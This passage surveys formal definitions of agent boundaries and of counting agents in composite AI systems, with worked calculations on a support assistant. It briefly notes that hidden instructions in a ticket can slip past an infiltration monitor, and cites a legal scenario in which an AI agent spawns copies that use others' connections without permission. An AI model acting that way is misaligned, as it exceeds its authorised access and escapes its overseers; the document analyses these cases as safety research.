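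## Boundary measures proposed by alignment researchers

Few boundaries in a running system are perfect Markov blankets, because some influence usually gets around them. In 2022, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch proposed measuring this leakage in bits, with separate numbers for what gets in and what gets out. An analyst can calculate both numbers for any candidate boundary, and could then compare candidates and pick the one that leaks least.

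Critch instead wanted to describe what it means to respect a living system without first working out what it prefers. Lakin (2023), in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]*, quotes his definition of a boundary as "the approximate causal separation of regions" in a physical or abstract space. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, a national border and a firewall around a computer network. He avoids the word "agent" because many living systems aren't very agentic, even if they have preferences in some meaningful sense. Using his measures to find the agent in a composite AI system goes beyond what he claimed.

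### Infiltration and exfiltration

Critch splits the complete state of the world into four parts: the interior of a system ($V$, for "viscera"), its actions ($A$), its perceptions ($P$) and the environment ($E$). The actions and perceptions make up the boundary. Actions are the boundary features that the interior mainly controls, and perceptions are those that the environment mainly controls. The four parts must cover the whole state without overlapping.

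Infiltration is the information that enters the system without passing through its perceptions:

$$\mathrm{Infil} = \operatorname{Agg}_t\; I\big((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1});\, E_t \mid V_t, A_t, P_t\big).$$

Infiltration is how much better we could forecast the interior and actions at the next time step if we knew the current environment as well as the current interior, actions and perceptions. Agg stands for any reasonable way of combining the values from each time step, such as an average or a maximum. A system can learn a lot about its surroundings and still have zero infiltration, as long as everything it learns arrives through $P$.

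Exfiltration is the mirror image, the information that leaves the interior without passing through the actions:

$$\mathrm{Exfil} = \operatorname{Agg}_t\; I\big((P_{t+1}, E_{t+1});\, V_t \mid A_t, P_t, E_t\big).$$

If both are zero, the boundary is perfect. Critch calls the general case an approximate directed Markov blanket. It is directed because influence flows inwards through one part of the boundary and outwards through the other, whereas Pearl's definition treats the two sides of a blanket alike.

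Scott Garrabrant liked the attention to direction but doubted that every boundary divides neatly into actions and perceptions, because both sides, or neither, seem to control some features. Critch replied that one could use Shapley values to calculate how much each side controls a feature and assign the feature accordingly. An analyst would still need another way to decide which features belong in the boundary, since this rule only sorts features already in it.

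### A decision rule that keeps itself true

Critch requires a living system to be part of the world, to have a boundary, and to act and perceive through that boundary. He adds a fourth condition, that the interior and the boundary together carry out a decision-making process that perpetuates all four properties, including this one. Low leakage across the boundary is therefore not enough to make something a living system. The definition is deliberately circular because it describes a thing that maintains itself as the kind of thing it is.

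Critch defines a decision rule as a function that takes a system's current interior, actions and perceptions, and gives probabilities for its next interior and actions. The rule ignores the environment, so it can be exactly right only if infiltration is zero. Critch measures how far the rule's predictions differ from the system's behaviour and combines these errors over a period. If the total stays small, the boundary has remained fairly intact, and the system has done nothing to make the rule stop applying to it. The rule need not lead to good decisions, and the system need not optimise anything, because the error measures only how well the rule predicts the system's behaviour.

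The environment has a corresponding rule, which works well when exfiltration is small. The rule stays accurate only if the surroundings are hospitable enough, and Critch suggests that this condition could define what it means for a living system to have a niche.

### Scoring the support assistant

We can score the language of the support assistant's replies by hand. As before, the next reply copies the note's language with probability 0.9, and at each step there is a 0.2 probability that a second program overwrites the note with a coin toss. To apply Critch's formula, we also have to specify when the coin is tossed. We assume that the second program always holds a fresh coin toss, its waiting bit, and that chance determines during the step whether it writes that bit over the note. Tickets and tool calls don't affect the language, so we leave them out.

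If the boundary encloses only the model, the memory store is outside it. The model keeps no state between calls, so it has no interior, and its only action is the language of the reply. The next reply can be predicted from the current note with 90% accuracy, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. Without the note, it can be predicted only from the current reply. The current reply and the current note each match the previous note with probability 0.9, so they match each other with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The next reply therefore matches the current one with probability 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756, which leaves 0.802 bits of uncertainty. Infiltration is the difference, 0.802 − 0.469 = 0.333 bits per step.

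Moving the store inside makes the note the interior and leaves only the second program outside. Given the current note, the next note has 0.469 bits of uncertainty. Suppose we also know the waiting bit. Half the time, the waiting bit equals the note, so the note can't change. Otherwise, the note changes with probability 0.2, and the uncertainty is 0.722 bits. The average is 0.361 bits, so infiltration is 0.469 − 0.361 = 0.108 bits. The next reply adds nothing to infiltration, because it depends only on the note.

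If we move the second program inside the candidate too, nothing outside affects the candidate, and infiltration is 0. Infiltration is also 0 if the candidate is the model alone and we count the retrieved note as a perception. The next reply depends only on the note, which the formula now treats as known, so knowing the second program's waiting bit doesn't help predict the reply.

| Candidate | Interior | Perceptions | Infiltration (bits per step) |
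|---|---|---|---|
| Model, store outside | None | None | 0.333 |
| Model and store | Note | None | 0.108 |
| Model, store and second program | Note, waiting bit | None | 0 |
| Model, note counted as a perception | None | Note | 0 |

Widening the boundary lowered the score until the candidate included everything that mattered. A candidate that contains the whole world always scores 0, because no environment is left to leak in. Anything that never changes, such as the model's weights, also always scores 0. Relabelling the note as a perception had the same effect as absorbing the second program, although it changed nothing about the system. The new label fits Critch's description of perceptions rather well, because the model never writes the note.

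Widening the candidate to include the store doesn't always reduce infiltration. We assumed when the second program tosses its coin, and other timings fit the logs equally well. If the program has already determined whether to write before the step begins, its state and the current note together fix the next note. Infiltration for the model and store then rises from 0.108 to 0.469 bits, which is higher than the 0.333 bits for the model alone. If the program tosses its coin during the step, its current state contains no information about the next note, and infiltration is 0. The notes and replies follow the same probabilities in all three cases, so an analyst with only those records couldn't tell which candidate has the least infiltration.

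Critch requires a complete description of the world, so the highest figure may be the right one, because ordinary software draws its "random" numbers from a generator whose state fixes them in advance. But then the model's own random choices must also be treated as fixed by a generator's state. If that generator is outside the candidate, even the figure in the last row of the table rises to 0.469.

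The scores also depend on which histories we average over. In a test where every note is French and the second program never runs, the note carries no information, and all four candidates score 0. The test can reveal the leak only if the note varies. An experimenter could vary it deliberately, which would bring the measure closer to the causal tests of adaptation.

Ranking the candidates by exfiltration can give a different order. Suppose a monitoring program outside the assistant copies the note into a log at every step. For the model alone, exfiltration is 0 because the model has no interior to leak. For the model and store, the log receives the current note directly, without waiting for a reply. The previous log entry already predicts that note with 90% accuracy, so exfiltration is 0.469 bits per step. Including the store therefore reduces one leak from 0.333 to 0.108 but creates another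 of 0.469. Critch doesn't say how to weigh one leak against the other, and didn't need to, because he wasn't ranking candidates.

### Would the decision rule or a penalty on size help?

Critch's fourth condition, used as a measure of fit, adds very little that could rule out the trivial boundaries. One of his two examples of description error is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the extra surprise, in bits, of someone who predicts the system from the rule instead of from the true probabilities. With this measure, the smallest error any rule can achieve equals infiltration. For the model with the store outside, the best rule is "repeat the last language with probability 0.756", and its error is 0.333 bits. Choosing the candidate with the best-fitting rule is therefore the same as choosing the one with the least infiltration, unless the analyst allows only some kinds of rule.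 Allowing only simple rules might change the ranking, but the result would then depend on what counts as simple.

The requirement that the system perpetuate itself could rule out more, depending on how we read it. On a weak reading, the system only has to avoid destroying its own boundary. The support assistant passes, as would a script that replaced the model, because neither one's actions affect the boundary. On a strong reading, the system's decisions must help the boundary last. The choice of reply language then fails, since engineers and an operating system maintain the software whatever language it uses. The tool calls might pass if the owner would shut down an assistant that solved too few tickets. To find out, we would have to change the calls and see whether the owner shut the assistant down. Measuring infiltration and exfiltration can't replace this test of the calls' consequences.

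A penalty on size is easier to calculate. Suppose we add $\lambda$ bits to the score for every bit of memory inside the candidate. The first three candidates then score 0.333, 0.108 + $\lambda$ and 2$\lambda$. The whole system scores lowest if $\lambda$ is below 0.108, the model with its store scores lowest between 0.108 and 0.225, and the model alone scores lowest above 0.225. The theory doesn't specify $\lambda$, so it doesn't determine which of the three is best.

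The fourth candidate, the model, beats the others at every positive $\lambda$ because it has neither memory nor infiltration. This is little evidence of agency, since the gateway gets the same perfect score if the model's call counts as the gateway's perception, and so does any component that works out its output from its inputs alone. Penalising perceptions at the same rate wouldn't separate the model from the gateway either, because each would incur the penalty for one bit. A penalised score favours small parts with clean interfaces, which are common in software.

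### Agents that move

In 2023, the alignment researcher Abram Demski raised a more basic objection to using Markov blankets as the boundaries of agents. He credited the argument to Sam Eisenstat. A Markov blanket is a set of nodes in a fixed graph. Suppose each node describes a small region of space at a particular time, and a grasshopper may jump left or right depending on what it sees. A blanket drawn around both possible paths encloses empty air as well as the grasshopper, while one drawn around only the places where the grasshopper is certain to be misses it after the jump.

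Observing which way the grasshopper goes doesn't help identify its Markov blanket, because conditional independence is a property of the probabilities before the values are known. Once every value is known, all the variables are trivially independent, so any set of them is a blanket. Demski saw one workaround, which was to start with a graph that has a node for the grasshopper wherever it is. But drawing that node requires having already found the grasshopper, which is what the blanket was supposed to help with.

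A software service that handles many conversations may keep a customer's note on one server today and another tomorrow, depending on the load, so no fixed set of memory addresses holds that customer's assistant and nothing else.

John Wentworth replied that the objection holds only against a narrow notion of a blanket, which he called structural. In general, a blanket can be any random variable that makes one part of the world independent of another. It can be a function of the whole state, such as the temperature of the grasshopper's surface, wherever that surface is. Critch's definition already has this form, because he defines the boundary as a function of the complete state of the world.

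Demski accepted the point and withdrew his claim. He had unnecessarily assumed that a blanket must relate neatly to an underlying causal graph. A probabilistic model can simply be a set of possible events with probabilities, and one can define variables such as "surface temperature" afterwards.

Wentworth was less satisfied with his own reply than Demski was. He argued that if we don't know where the agent is, we presumably don't know which function of the state to use, so the simple account is still missing something about the agent's location. Demski disagreed, saying we can know that the temperature and lighting of the skin form a blanket without knowing where the skin is. Demski is right about the definition, but Wentworth's worry applies when searching for an agent, because only someone who already has the concept of skin can use "the temperature of the skin" as a variable. In the software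 example, an analyst who uses the scaffold's table of where each conversation is stored is relying on engineers who have already decided what belongs together.

The reply also makes the search far larger. If the support assistant's seven variables have two values each, there are 126 subsets to try as the inside of a boundary. But the variables have 2⁷ = 128 joint states, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, ways to define a single yes-or-no variable on them.

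Demski identified another problem, which is that an arbitrary function of the state needn't have any causal properties, and Critch needs them to tell perceptions from actions. A blanket built from a causal graph has inputs and outputs because it inherits the direction of the arrows. Let the function $M$ be 1 when the note and the reply are in the same language. $M$ is a valid random variable, but an experimenter can set it to 1 by editing either the note or the reply. Editing the note changes what the model will write next, while editing the reply does not, so setting $M$ to 1 has no single effect.

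One repair would admit only functions that form their own causal model, in which setting a coarse variable has the same effect however the underlying details are set. "This customer's note, wherever it is stored" would qualify, but $M$ would not. This rules out many odd boundaries while letting the boundary move. It doesn't determine whether the boundary should enclose the model alone or the model with its store, since both have variables that meet this condition.

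### Frames and boundaries

Garrabrant approaches the problem from the agent's choices instead of its location. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define a frame by three things: a set $A$ of options for the agent, a set $E$ of states of the environment, and a function that gives the possible world resulting from each pair,

$$A \times E \to W.$$

A frame is thus a generalised decision table. For the support assistant, we can let the agent's options be the two tool calls, let the environment's states be whether the gateway obeys, and let each possible world record only which tool runs:

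| | Gateway obeys | Gateway runs the other tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Call tool 0** | Tool 0 runs | Tool 1 runs |
| **Call tool 1** | Tool 1 runs | Tool 0 runs |

Garrabrant et al. treat two rows with identical entries as the same option. If the gateway always ran tool 1, the two rows would be identical, and the agent would have only one option. If the worlds also recorded which tool the model called, the rows would differ again. The result depends on the level of detail, as in the causal tests, but this framework has explicit rules for moving between finer and coarser sets of worlds.

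A frame can't be used to discover an agent, because building one requires assuming that the rows are choices an agent can freely make. Swapping the rows and columns of any frame produces another valid frame. In this table, the swapped version has the same entries, so the mathematics doesn't distinguish a model choosing between tools from a gateway treated as choosing whether to obey. Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) acknowledges that many frames fit the same set of possible worlds.

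*Boundaries vs Frames* (Garrabrant, 2022) responds to Critch by distinguishing what Garrabrant calls drawing a boundary from choosing a frame. Drawing a boundary divides a collection of objects into those inside and those outside. Choosing a frame factors the set of possible states, which means identifying each state by two independent features, as a square on a chessboard is identified by its row and column.

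Every boundary gives a frame, because the states of the inside and the outside together fix the state of the whole, but not every frame comes from a boundary. With just the tool called ($D$) and the tool run ($X$), there is one way to divide the model from the gateway but three ways to factor the four joint states: by $D$ and $X$, by $D$ and whether the two agree, or by $X$ and whether the two agree. No component holds the agreement, so the last two frames have no corresponding boundary. With three components of one bit each, there are 3 ways to divide them into two groups and 840 ways to factor their eight states into a feature with two values and a feature with four.

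Garrabrant prefers frames because the world isn't already divided into objects, and any division we start from could be wrong. He also wants to describe things that have no obvious location, such as a meme or an algorithm, and expects such "informational organisms" to become more powerful relative to physical ones. A language model is a fair example, since the same weights can run on thousands of machines at once.

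He had earlier hoped for one true factorisation of the world underlying all the others. By 2022 he expected instead to need several frames with no common refinement. If he is right, two people may divide the same system into agent and environment in ways that share no set of basic variables, with neither division being a more detailed version of the other.

Critch agreed with the distinction but not the terminology. He wanted "boundary" to cover social boundaries too, which are hard to express as a division of particles but may be easy to express as a blanket in a more abstract space. Garrabrant accepted this and said he would mostly use "boundary" for both.

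They also differ over whether a boundary has any thickness. A thin boundary leaves everything either inside or outside. In a thick one, as Garrabrant describes it, a shared part belongs to both sides, and the two sides are independent once we know the state of that part. The assistant's prompt fits this description quite well, since the scaffold writes it and the model reads it. Treating the boundary as thick removes the dispute over which side the prompt belongs to, but an evaluator would still have to know who is responsible for what the prompt contains.

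### Boundaries as a definition of safety

Chris Lakin and davidad (David Dalrymple) want to use boundaries to define harm. Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* suggests defining an agent's safety largely as the preservation of its boundary, which he prefers to call a membrane. A bacterium survives only if its membrane does, and a person's mind stays intact only if it can resist manipulation. Infiltration would measure how far something had pierced the membrane. An AI system could then avoid harming people without a complete theory of what they want.

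According to *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023), davidad hopes that boundaries can supply a minimal morality for the first powerful AI systems ("MVP" is the business term for the simplest product worth releasing). His plan for such systems, the Open Agency Architecture, includes a formal model of the world in which people state what they want. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) reports that he would express most of these wishes as prohibitions on the system violating Markov blankets.

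In a comment on Lakin's proposal, davidad gives a more exact definition of piercing. He starts with an abstract model of a person in which outside influences arrive only through the senses. He measures this model's prediction error relative to that of the best model that divides the world the same way but lets influences cross anywhere. An act pierces the boundary if it makes this relative error larger than it would otherwise have been. A boundary that always leaks a little therefore doesn't count as constantly violated.

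He applied the definition to a list of awkward cases from another commenter:

- Speaking to someone doesn't pierce their boundary, because the sound arrives through the senses in the usual way.
- Encasing someone's house in concrete probably does, because the model expects people to be able to walk out into the street.
- Destroying someone's food supply almost surely doesn't, so an AI system would also need positive goals such as providing clean water and food.
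- Showing someone an advertisement might, if its effect goes beyond what ordinary human interaction does.

He sees advertising as a weak point of the idea and thinks psychological harm needs additional criteria. He mentions the option of forbidding autonomous superhuman systems from sending any messages to humans.

A similar weakness appears in composite AI systems. If hidden instructions in a customer's ticket make the support assistant misuse a tool, the attack arrives through the prompt. The prompt is a perception, so infiltration is 0 however much damage the attack does. An evaluator who monitored only infiltration would catch tampering with the model's memory but miss the hidden instructions.

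A system that protected boundaries too strictly would also block crossings that people consent to, such as a surgeon cutting a patient's skin. Critch discusses two single-celled organisms that open their membranes to exchange DNA. He doesn't count this as a violation, because each cell opens through its own decision rule. Davidad thinks a full account of protocols for consensual crossings would be better than his own version, but doesn't yet see how to fill in the mathematics.

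Another commenter doubts that any reasonably precise definition could be useful and also come close to guaranteeing safety. If the membrane is narrow, there will be ways to torture or destroy someone without touching it. If people claim their entire state as their membrane, everyone pierces everyone else's all the time, and the definition would have to rely entirely on implied consent. A reply fairly objects that this is a general claim without a general proof. But the second case is the moral counterpart of the candidate that scores 0 by including everything, and a definition of safety would need some limit on what people may claim.

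Using boundaries this way requires less of the measure than searching for agents does. Everyone already agrees that a human being is there and roughly where the skin is, so the measure only has to detect damage. Lakin eventually wants AI systems to locate the boundaries by themselves, and suggests methods like those of Kenton and colleagues. The measure would then depend on a separate way to find them.

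### Later work

Mathematicians have tried to make the idea more rigorous. Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024) reports from a workshop on mathematical boundaries held that April. It concludes that double categorical systems theory, a branch of mathematics that describes systems and how they fit together, is a natural language for the subject. Such a language makes it easier to state a boundary exactly, but its user still has to choose the boundary.

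*Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025) tries to find agents directly in data. It proposes accepting any boundary that leaks less than a small amount of mutual information, $\varepsilon$. It argues that all real boundaries leak, and that they have to, because otherwise an agent couldn't learn or communicate. This argument holds for a boundary that blocks all information, but not for Critch's, which lets information in through perceptions without counting it as a leak.

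As with other approximate blankets, whether a boundary passes depends on the threshold $\varepsilon$. In the support assistant, a boundary around the model fails at 0.1 bits whether the model's store is outside or inside it. At 0.2 bits, only the boundary with the store inside passes, and at 0.4 bits both pass. *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* proposes setting $\varepsilon$ according to how well the outside predicts the inside. It also proposes looking for boundaries among quantities that stay the same under transformations, rather than among raw measurements, which might help with agents that move.

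*Identifying Agentic Substructures via Causal Emergence and Graph Learning*, a working draft from February 2026, looks for the level of description at which a system's present state has the most causal influence on its next state. It also reconstructs which parts send signals to which. It argues that for systems under selection pressure, both methods lead to the same scale, the one at which Markov blankets naturally form, because selection favours causal power. If so, researchers could calculate the scale instead of choosing it arbitrarily. Whether the argument applies to AI systems depends largely on what counts as selection. Training shapes a model's weights according to results, but engineers often place the boundary between a model and its memory store for convenience, so that boundary may not maximise causal power.

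Hallgren, in *Markov Blanket Discovery via Minimum Cut*, claims that finding a blanket is the same problem as splitting a graph in two by cutting the links with the lowest total weight. Each link's weight is the mutual information between the variables it joins, and a standard algorithm finds the cut. This is attractive for software because the algorithm is fast and doesn't need a candidate to be proposed first.

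We can apply the measure to the tool called ($D$), the tool run ($X$) and the outcome ($U$), assuming that the model calls each tool half the time. The weights are 0.189 bits between $D$ and $X$, 0.531 between $X$ and $U$, and 0.119 between $D$ and $U$. Separating $D$ from the other two cuts a total weight of 0.189 + 0.119 = 0.307 bits after rounding, less than separating $X$ or $U$ would, so the boundary falls between the model and the gateway. If the gateway is improved until it runs the tool the model called 95% of the time, the weights become 0.714, 0.531 and 0.416. Because the gateway now makes fewer mistakes, the lowest-weight cut, at 0.947 bits, separates $U$ from the other two and puts the gateway on the model's side of the boundary.

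The two problems also differ slightly. If the gateway follows the call exactly half the time, the call and the gateway's fault together determine which tool runs. But no two of these three variables share any information, so every link, and therefore every cut, has a weight of 0. The call's Markov blanket still contains both the tool that runs and the fault.

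## Deciding whether several models form one agent

Many composite systems contain more than one model. A directing model may divide a task among helpers, or many copies of one model may work in a shared set of files. Even if each running model is an agent, the group might also be an agent, or the only agent that matters. Causal tests, measures of shared information and theories of how preferences combine are all relevant to whether the group is an agent, and some legal scholars want to settle the question with a register.

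### The same system as two agents or one

In the discovery algorithm of Kenton and colleagues, decisions belong to the same agent if terminal edges connect them through a utility. Their actor-critic example, a common design in reinforcement learning, shows how the number of agents can change with the variables. A critic predicts how much reward each action will bring ($Q$), and an actor chooses an action ($A$). The action leads to a state and then to a reward ($R$). The actor's utility $Y$ is the critic's prediction for the chosen action, and the critic's utility $W$ is higher the closer that prediction comes to the actual reward:

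$$Y = Q(A), \qquad W = -(R - Y)^2.$$

Suppose the support assistant worked this way, with a critic that predicts each tool's success rate and an actor that learns to call the tool with the higher prediction. If the two tools swap success rates, retraining changes the critic's predictions, and the actor then changes its call. If the analyst holds the critic's rule fixed, swapping the rates has no effect on the actor. The actor's rule responds only to the prediction as an end in itself, and the critic's rule only to accuracy. No terminal edge connects these two pairs, so the algorithm finds two agents.

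An analyst who records only the action, the state and the reward finds one agent. The action changes when the tools are swapped, so it is a decision, and the reward is its utility. Kenton and colleagues consider this coarser graph an accurate, less detailed description of the same system. If both the coarser and the finer sets of variables are reasonable, the system has no determinate number of agents.

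The number of agents an analyst identifies also affects what they conclude about safety. Kenton and colleagues report a doubt raised by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had considered a plausible-looking diagram in which only the critic is an agent. Standard incentive analysis of that diagram wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence the state or the reward. The two-agent graph corrects the diagram, but the analyst still has to consider what the agents do together, because the critic aims for accurate predictions, the actor aims for a high prediction, and only the combination pursues reward. Someone who checked each model in a larger system separately could miss a goal in the same way.

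### A shared score can merge everyone

The algorithm makes the opposite mistake in an assistance game, a model of a robot helping a human. The human knows their own preferences and makes two decisions. The robot sees those decisions but not the preferences, and makes two of its own. Both receive the same utility. Terminal edges connect all four decisions to that utility, so the algorithm reports a single agent. Kenton's group accepts that this is wrong. The example violates the assumption that no two agents share a connected group of decisions and utilities.

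A directing model and its helpers can easily break it too. Suppose a customer has one of two faults, and a different tool repairs each. The customer describes the fault in a ticket. The directing model reads the ticket and sends an instruction to a helper, which sees only that instruction and calls a tool. The owner trains both models on whether the ticket is solved, and the customer wants it solved too.

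Suppose the tools swap the faults they repair. Each party does best to reverse its choice if it alone can adapt: the helper calls the opposite tool, the director sends the opposite instruction, or the customer describes the opposite fault. If a coin toss chooses the tool, none of them has a reason to change. All three decisions therefore have terminal edges from the same utility, and the algorithm merges the two models and the customer into one agent. Any further helpers with the same score would also become part of that agent.

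If the owner instead trains the helper on how closely it follows instructions, the helper becomes a separate agent, while the customer and the director stay merged. Under normal conditions, the helper might make the same calls under both kinds of training. The algorithm counts separate goals, which may be what a safety analyst needs, but this count is a poor guide to how many parties took part.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that a condition called sufficient recall might distinguish agents that share a utility. It requires that a single agent's decision rules not depend on each other in a circle. Here, the director's best instruction depends on how the helper interprets it, and the helper's best interpretation depends on how the director writes. This circle would count against treating them as one agent. But two calls to a single model can form the same circle if the second call doesn't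 include the first call's input, so the condition might count one model as two agents.

### Measuring whether a group is more than its members

A shared score also doesn't show how closely the members work together. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests this with a guessing game. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents don't know the size of the group or each other's guesses. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

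The game is hard for agents that all behave alike. If the target is 54 and ten agents always make the same guess, their total can be 50 or 60 but never 54. Some of them have to guess differently from the rest.

Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that several variables provide together but not separately. For example, suppose an electronic gate outputs 1 exactly when its two inputs differ. If the inputs are independent coin tosses, neither alone provides any information about the output, but together they determine it. The opposite is redundancy, where several variables each provide the same information. Partial information decomposition divides the information two variables provide about a third into synergy, redundancy and the part unique to each.

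One measure, emergence capacity, applies this to pairs of agents. It asks how much the two current guesses reveal about the pair's next guesses only when taken together, and uses the median over all pairs. Another, the practical criterion, compares the group with its members:

$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1}).$$

Here $V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$, and $X_{k,t}$ is how far agent $k$'s guess is from an equal share of the target. A positive value means the group's current error provides more information about its next error than the total obtained by adding up what each agent's deviation provides separately. The measure can miss synergy when the agents' information is also redundant. If all ten agents carry the same information, for example, the formula subtracts it ten times.

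The last measure takes three agents at a time. $I_3$ is how much their current guesses together reveal about the group's next error, and $G_3$ is how much of that information is lost when only the most informative pair is used. To rule out chance patterns, Riedl compared the results with shuffled data. One shuffle mixed up which agent made which guess, and another shifted the agents' guesses in time relative to each other.

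The main experiment used groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents under three prompts, with 200 groups per prompt. The plain prompt gave only the rules. The persona prompt also gave each agent a name, an occupation and personality traits. The third prompt added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. The table shows the results, corrected for bias and for trends over time.

| | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
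|---|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion above zero | Yes (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶) | Yes (p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷) | Yes (p = 0.02) |
| Three agents jointly predict the next error ($I_3$) | No (p = 0.97) | No (p = 0.85) | Yes (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴) |
| A third agent adds to the best pair ($G_3$) | Slightly (p = 0.026) | No | No |

Emergence capacity was also above chance under all three prompts. The agents differed from one another more consistently when given personas, and more consistently still when also told to think about others. Riedl concludes that prompts can turn a collection of agents into an integrated collective.

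But which groups count as integrated depends on the measure. All three kinds of group showed synergy, so by that measure even the plain groups were integrated. By $I_3$, only the groups told to think about others were coordinated. In those groups, however, a third agent added nothing to the best pair, and Riedl describes their stable behaviour as informationally redundant. So an analyst who required synergy among three or more agents would not find it in the groups that look most like a unit.

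The evidence also concerns averages over many groups. In one version of the practical test, combining all the groups gave p < 10⁻¹⁶, but only about 3.5% of individual groups reached p < 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. Such a test can't establish that a particular group is integrated.

Integration also did not clearly help. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with both did better (p = 0.014). A test of whether the third prompt improved performance by increasing synergy fell just short of significance (p = 0.053). Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 had success rates similar to GPT-4.1's and also showed synergy, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept overshooting in both directions.

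Riedl warns that synergy doesn't imply sophisticated cognition and can arise in very simple systems. The electronic gate has as much synergy as its inputs allow, but nobody would call it an agent. The experiment also took the ten agents as given, so it could not have shown that the right number of parts was five or one. One could test whether the group adapts to consequences by reversing the game, so that higher guesses lower the total, and checking whether the group learns to guess higher after "too high". But ten members who each learned this separately would also pass.

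Later work has adopted the approach more than it has tested it. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that researchers should use the approach to check whether a system of several models is more than the sum of its parts, using Riedl's experiment as its example. It concludes that coordination requires a balance between integration and differentiation. For now, the evidence for that conclusion comes from one game in which the agents could not talk to each other, whereas a directing model and its helpers constantly exchange messages.

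### When every member prefers the group's choice

People often treat a committee or a firm as one agent when its members have reason to accept its decisions. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) formalize a version of this idea in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, where a higher probability means a stronger preference. An agent's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They choose this measure because developers train language models to give high log-probability to the training text.

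A group needs a rule for combining its members' probabilities, and there are two standard ones. With weights $\beta_i$ that add up to 1, they are

$$P_{\text{lin}}(o) = \sum_i \beta_i P_i(o), \qquad P_{\log}(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The linear rule takes an average. The logarithmic rule multiplies, so an outcome that any member considers very unlikely loses most of its probability. A member benefits from joining if its expected welfare is higher under the group's probabilities $P$ than under its own:

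$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log P_i] > \mathbb{E}_{P_i}[\log P_i].$$

Lee and colleagues prove that when there are only two possible outcomes and two agents assign them different probabilities, the logarithmic rule can't make one agent better off without making the other worse off. Suppose one model gives "repair the fault" a probability of 80% and another gives it 60%. With equal weights, the group gives it 71%. This is better for the second model but worse for the first, because the group is less likely to repair the fault than the first model would be alone.

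With three or more outcomes, every model can gain. In the following example, two models rank repairing the fault first but differ on which option comes second.

| | Repair | Refund | Pass to a person | First model's expected welfare (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 83% | 16% | 1% | −0.713 |
| Second model alone | 83% | 1% | 16% | −1.313 |
| Linear group | 83% | 8.5% | 8.5% | −1.013 |
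| Logarithmic group | 91.2% | 4.4% | 4.4% | −0.653 |

The first model does better in the logarithmic group than alone, and by symmetry so does the second. Each gives up most of its second choice, but their shared first choice gains more than enough to compensate. Both do worse in the linear group than alone. Lee and colleagues prove that the linear rule never benefits some members without harming others, however many outcomes there are. The rule works like drawing lots to decide whose preferences apply, so each member sometimes has to accept another's choice.

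Even under the logarithmic rule, a group of any size can have preferences for which every choice of weights leaves at least one member worse off. One possible criterion is to count a composite system as one agent only if all its members would gain from combining.

The criterion still wouldn't determine the number of agents. Lee and colleagues also prove that one can split any agent into any number of different subagents whose logarithmic combination is exactly the original. As with nested blankets, the existence of such a division is therefore no evidence that the agent is really made up of those subagents. Requiring every subagent to benefit rules out some divisions, but the result can depend on how finely the analyst divides the group. An agent may gain from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses. The group would then meet the requirement when the analyst counts its members,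 but not when the analyst counts their subagents.

A group of exact copies has the same probabilities as each copy, so no member gains or loses. The copies meet the criterion if it requires only that no member loses, but not if it requires every member to gain. Slightly altered copies can't all gain either, so the strict version has the odd result that the models that agree most don't count as one agent.

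Treating probabilities as preferences is also doubtful. A model that recommends a refund 16% of the time may be uncertain about what the customer needs, rather than have a weak preference for refunds. On this measure of welfare, the first model in the table would score even higher if the group always repaired the fault, so the measure ranks that policy above the model's own behaviour.

Lee and colleagues developed the theory for components inside a single network and don't claim that the subagents correspond to identifiable parts of it. The theory fits an ensemble, in which a program adds several models' output scores before choosing a word, because adding scores is exactly logarithmic pooling. A director and its helpers combine their work by sending messages and calling tools, so the result need not match any weighted product of their probabilities.

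### One agent that starts seventeen copies

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, approach the question from a legal perspective. In their main example, set in 2030, a user lets an AI agent improve a slow home internet connection. The agent, a fictional future version of Claude, starts seventeen copies of itself. The copies consult a service built on another company's model, while a cluster of small, cheap models examines the router and nearby access points. The household's Alexa coordinates with them.

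Three months later, two FBI agents arrive. The home network has been using other people's connections, including a defence contractor's. The small models no longer exist, and nobody can identify the copy of Claude that approved the change. Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors the story contains. The answer for the Claudes alone depends on the convention:

| What counts as one agent | Number of Claudes | Main difficulty |
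|---|---|---|
| A set of model weights | 1 | The copies have different tasks and memories |
| A running copy | 18 | Copies appear and vanish within minutes |
| A group with shared goals | From 1 to 18 | Nobody can observe the goals directly |

The other models might be separate agents because other companies made them, or they might belong to the same agent as the Claudes because they all worked together. The small models might be only minor parts of a larger agent.

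Each of Riedl's groups of ten contains ten agents only if every running copy counts as one agent, since all ten used the same model. Suppose an evaluation runs 100 copies of one model and 60 of them work together. Counting running copies gives 100 agents and counting weights gives one, while grouping copies by shared goals might make the 60 a single agent. Running copies are the easiest to count, because the scaffold usually keeps a separate record for each. But it still has to be decided whether a copy that stops and later resumes from a saved conversation counts once or twice.

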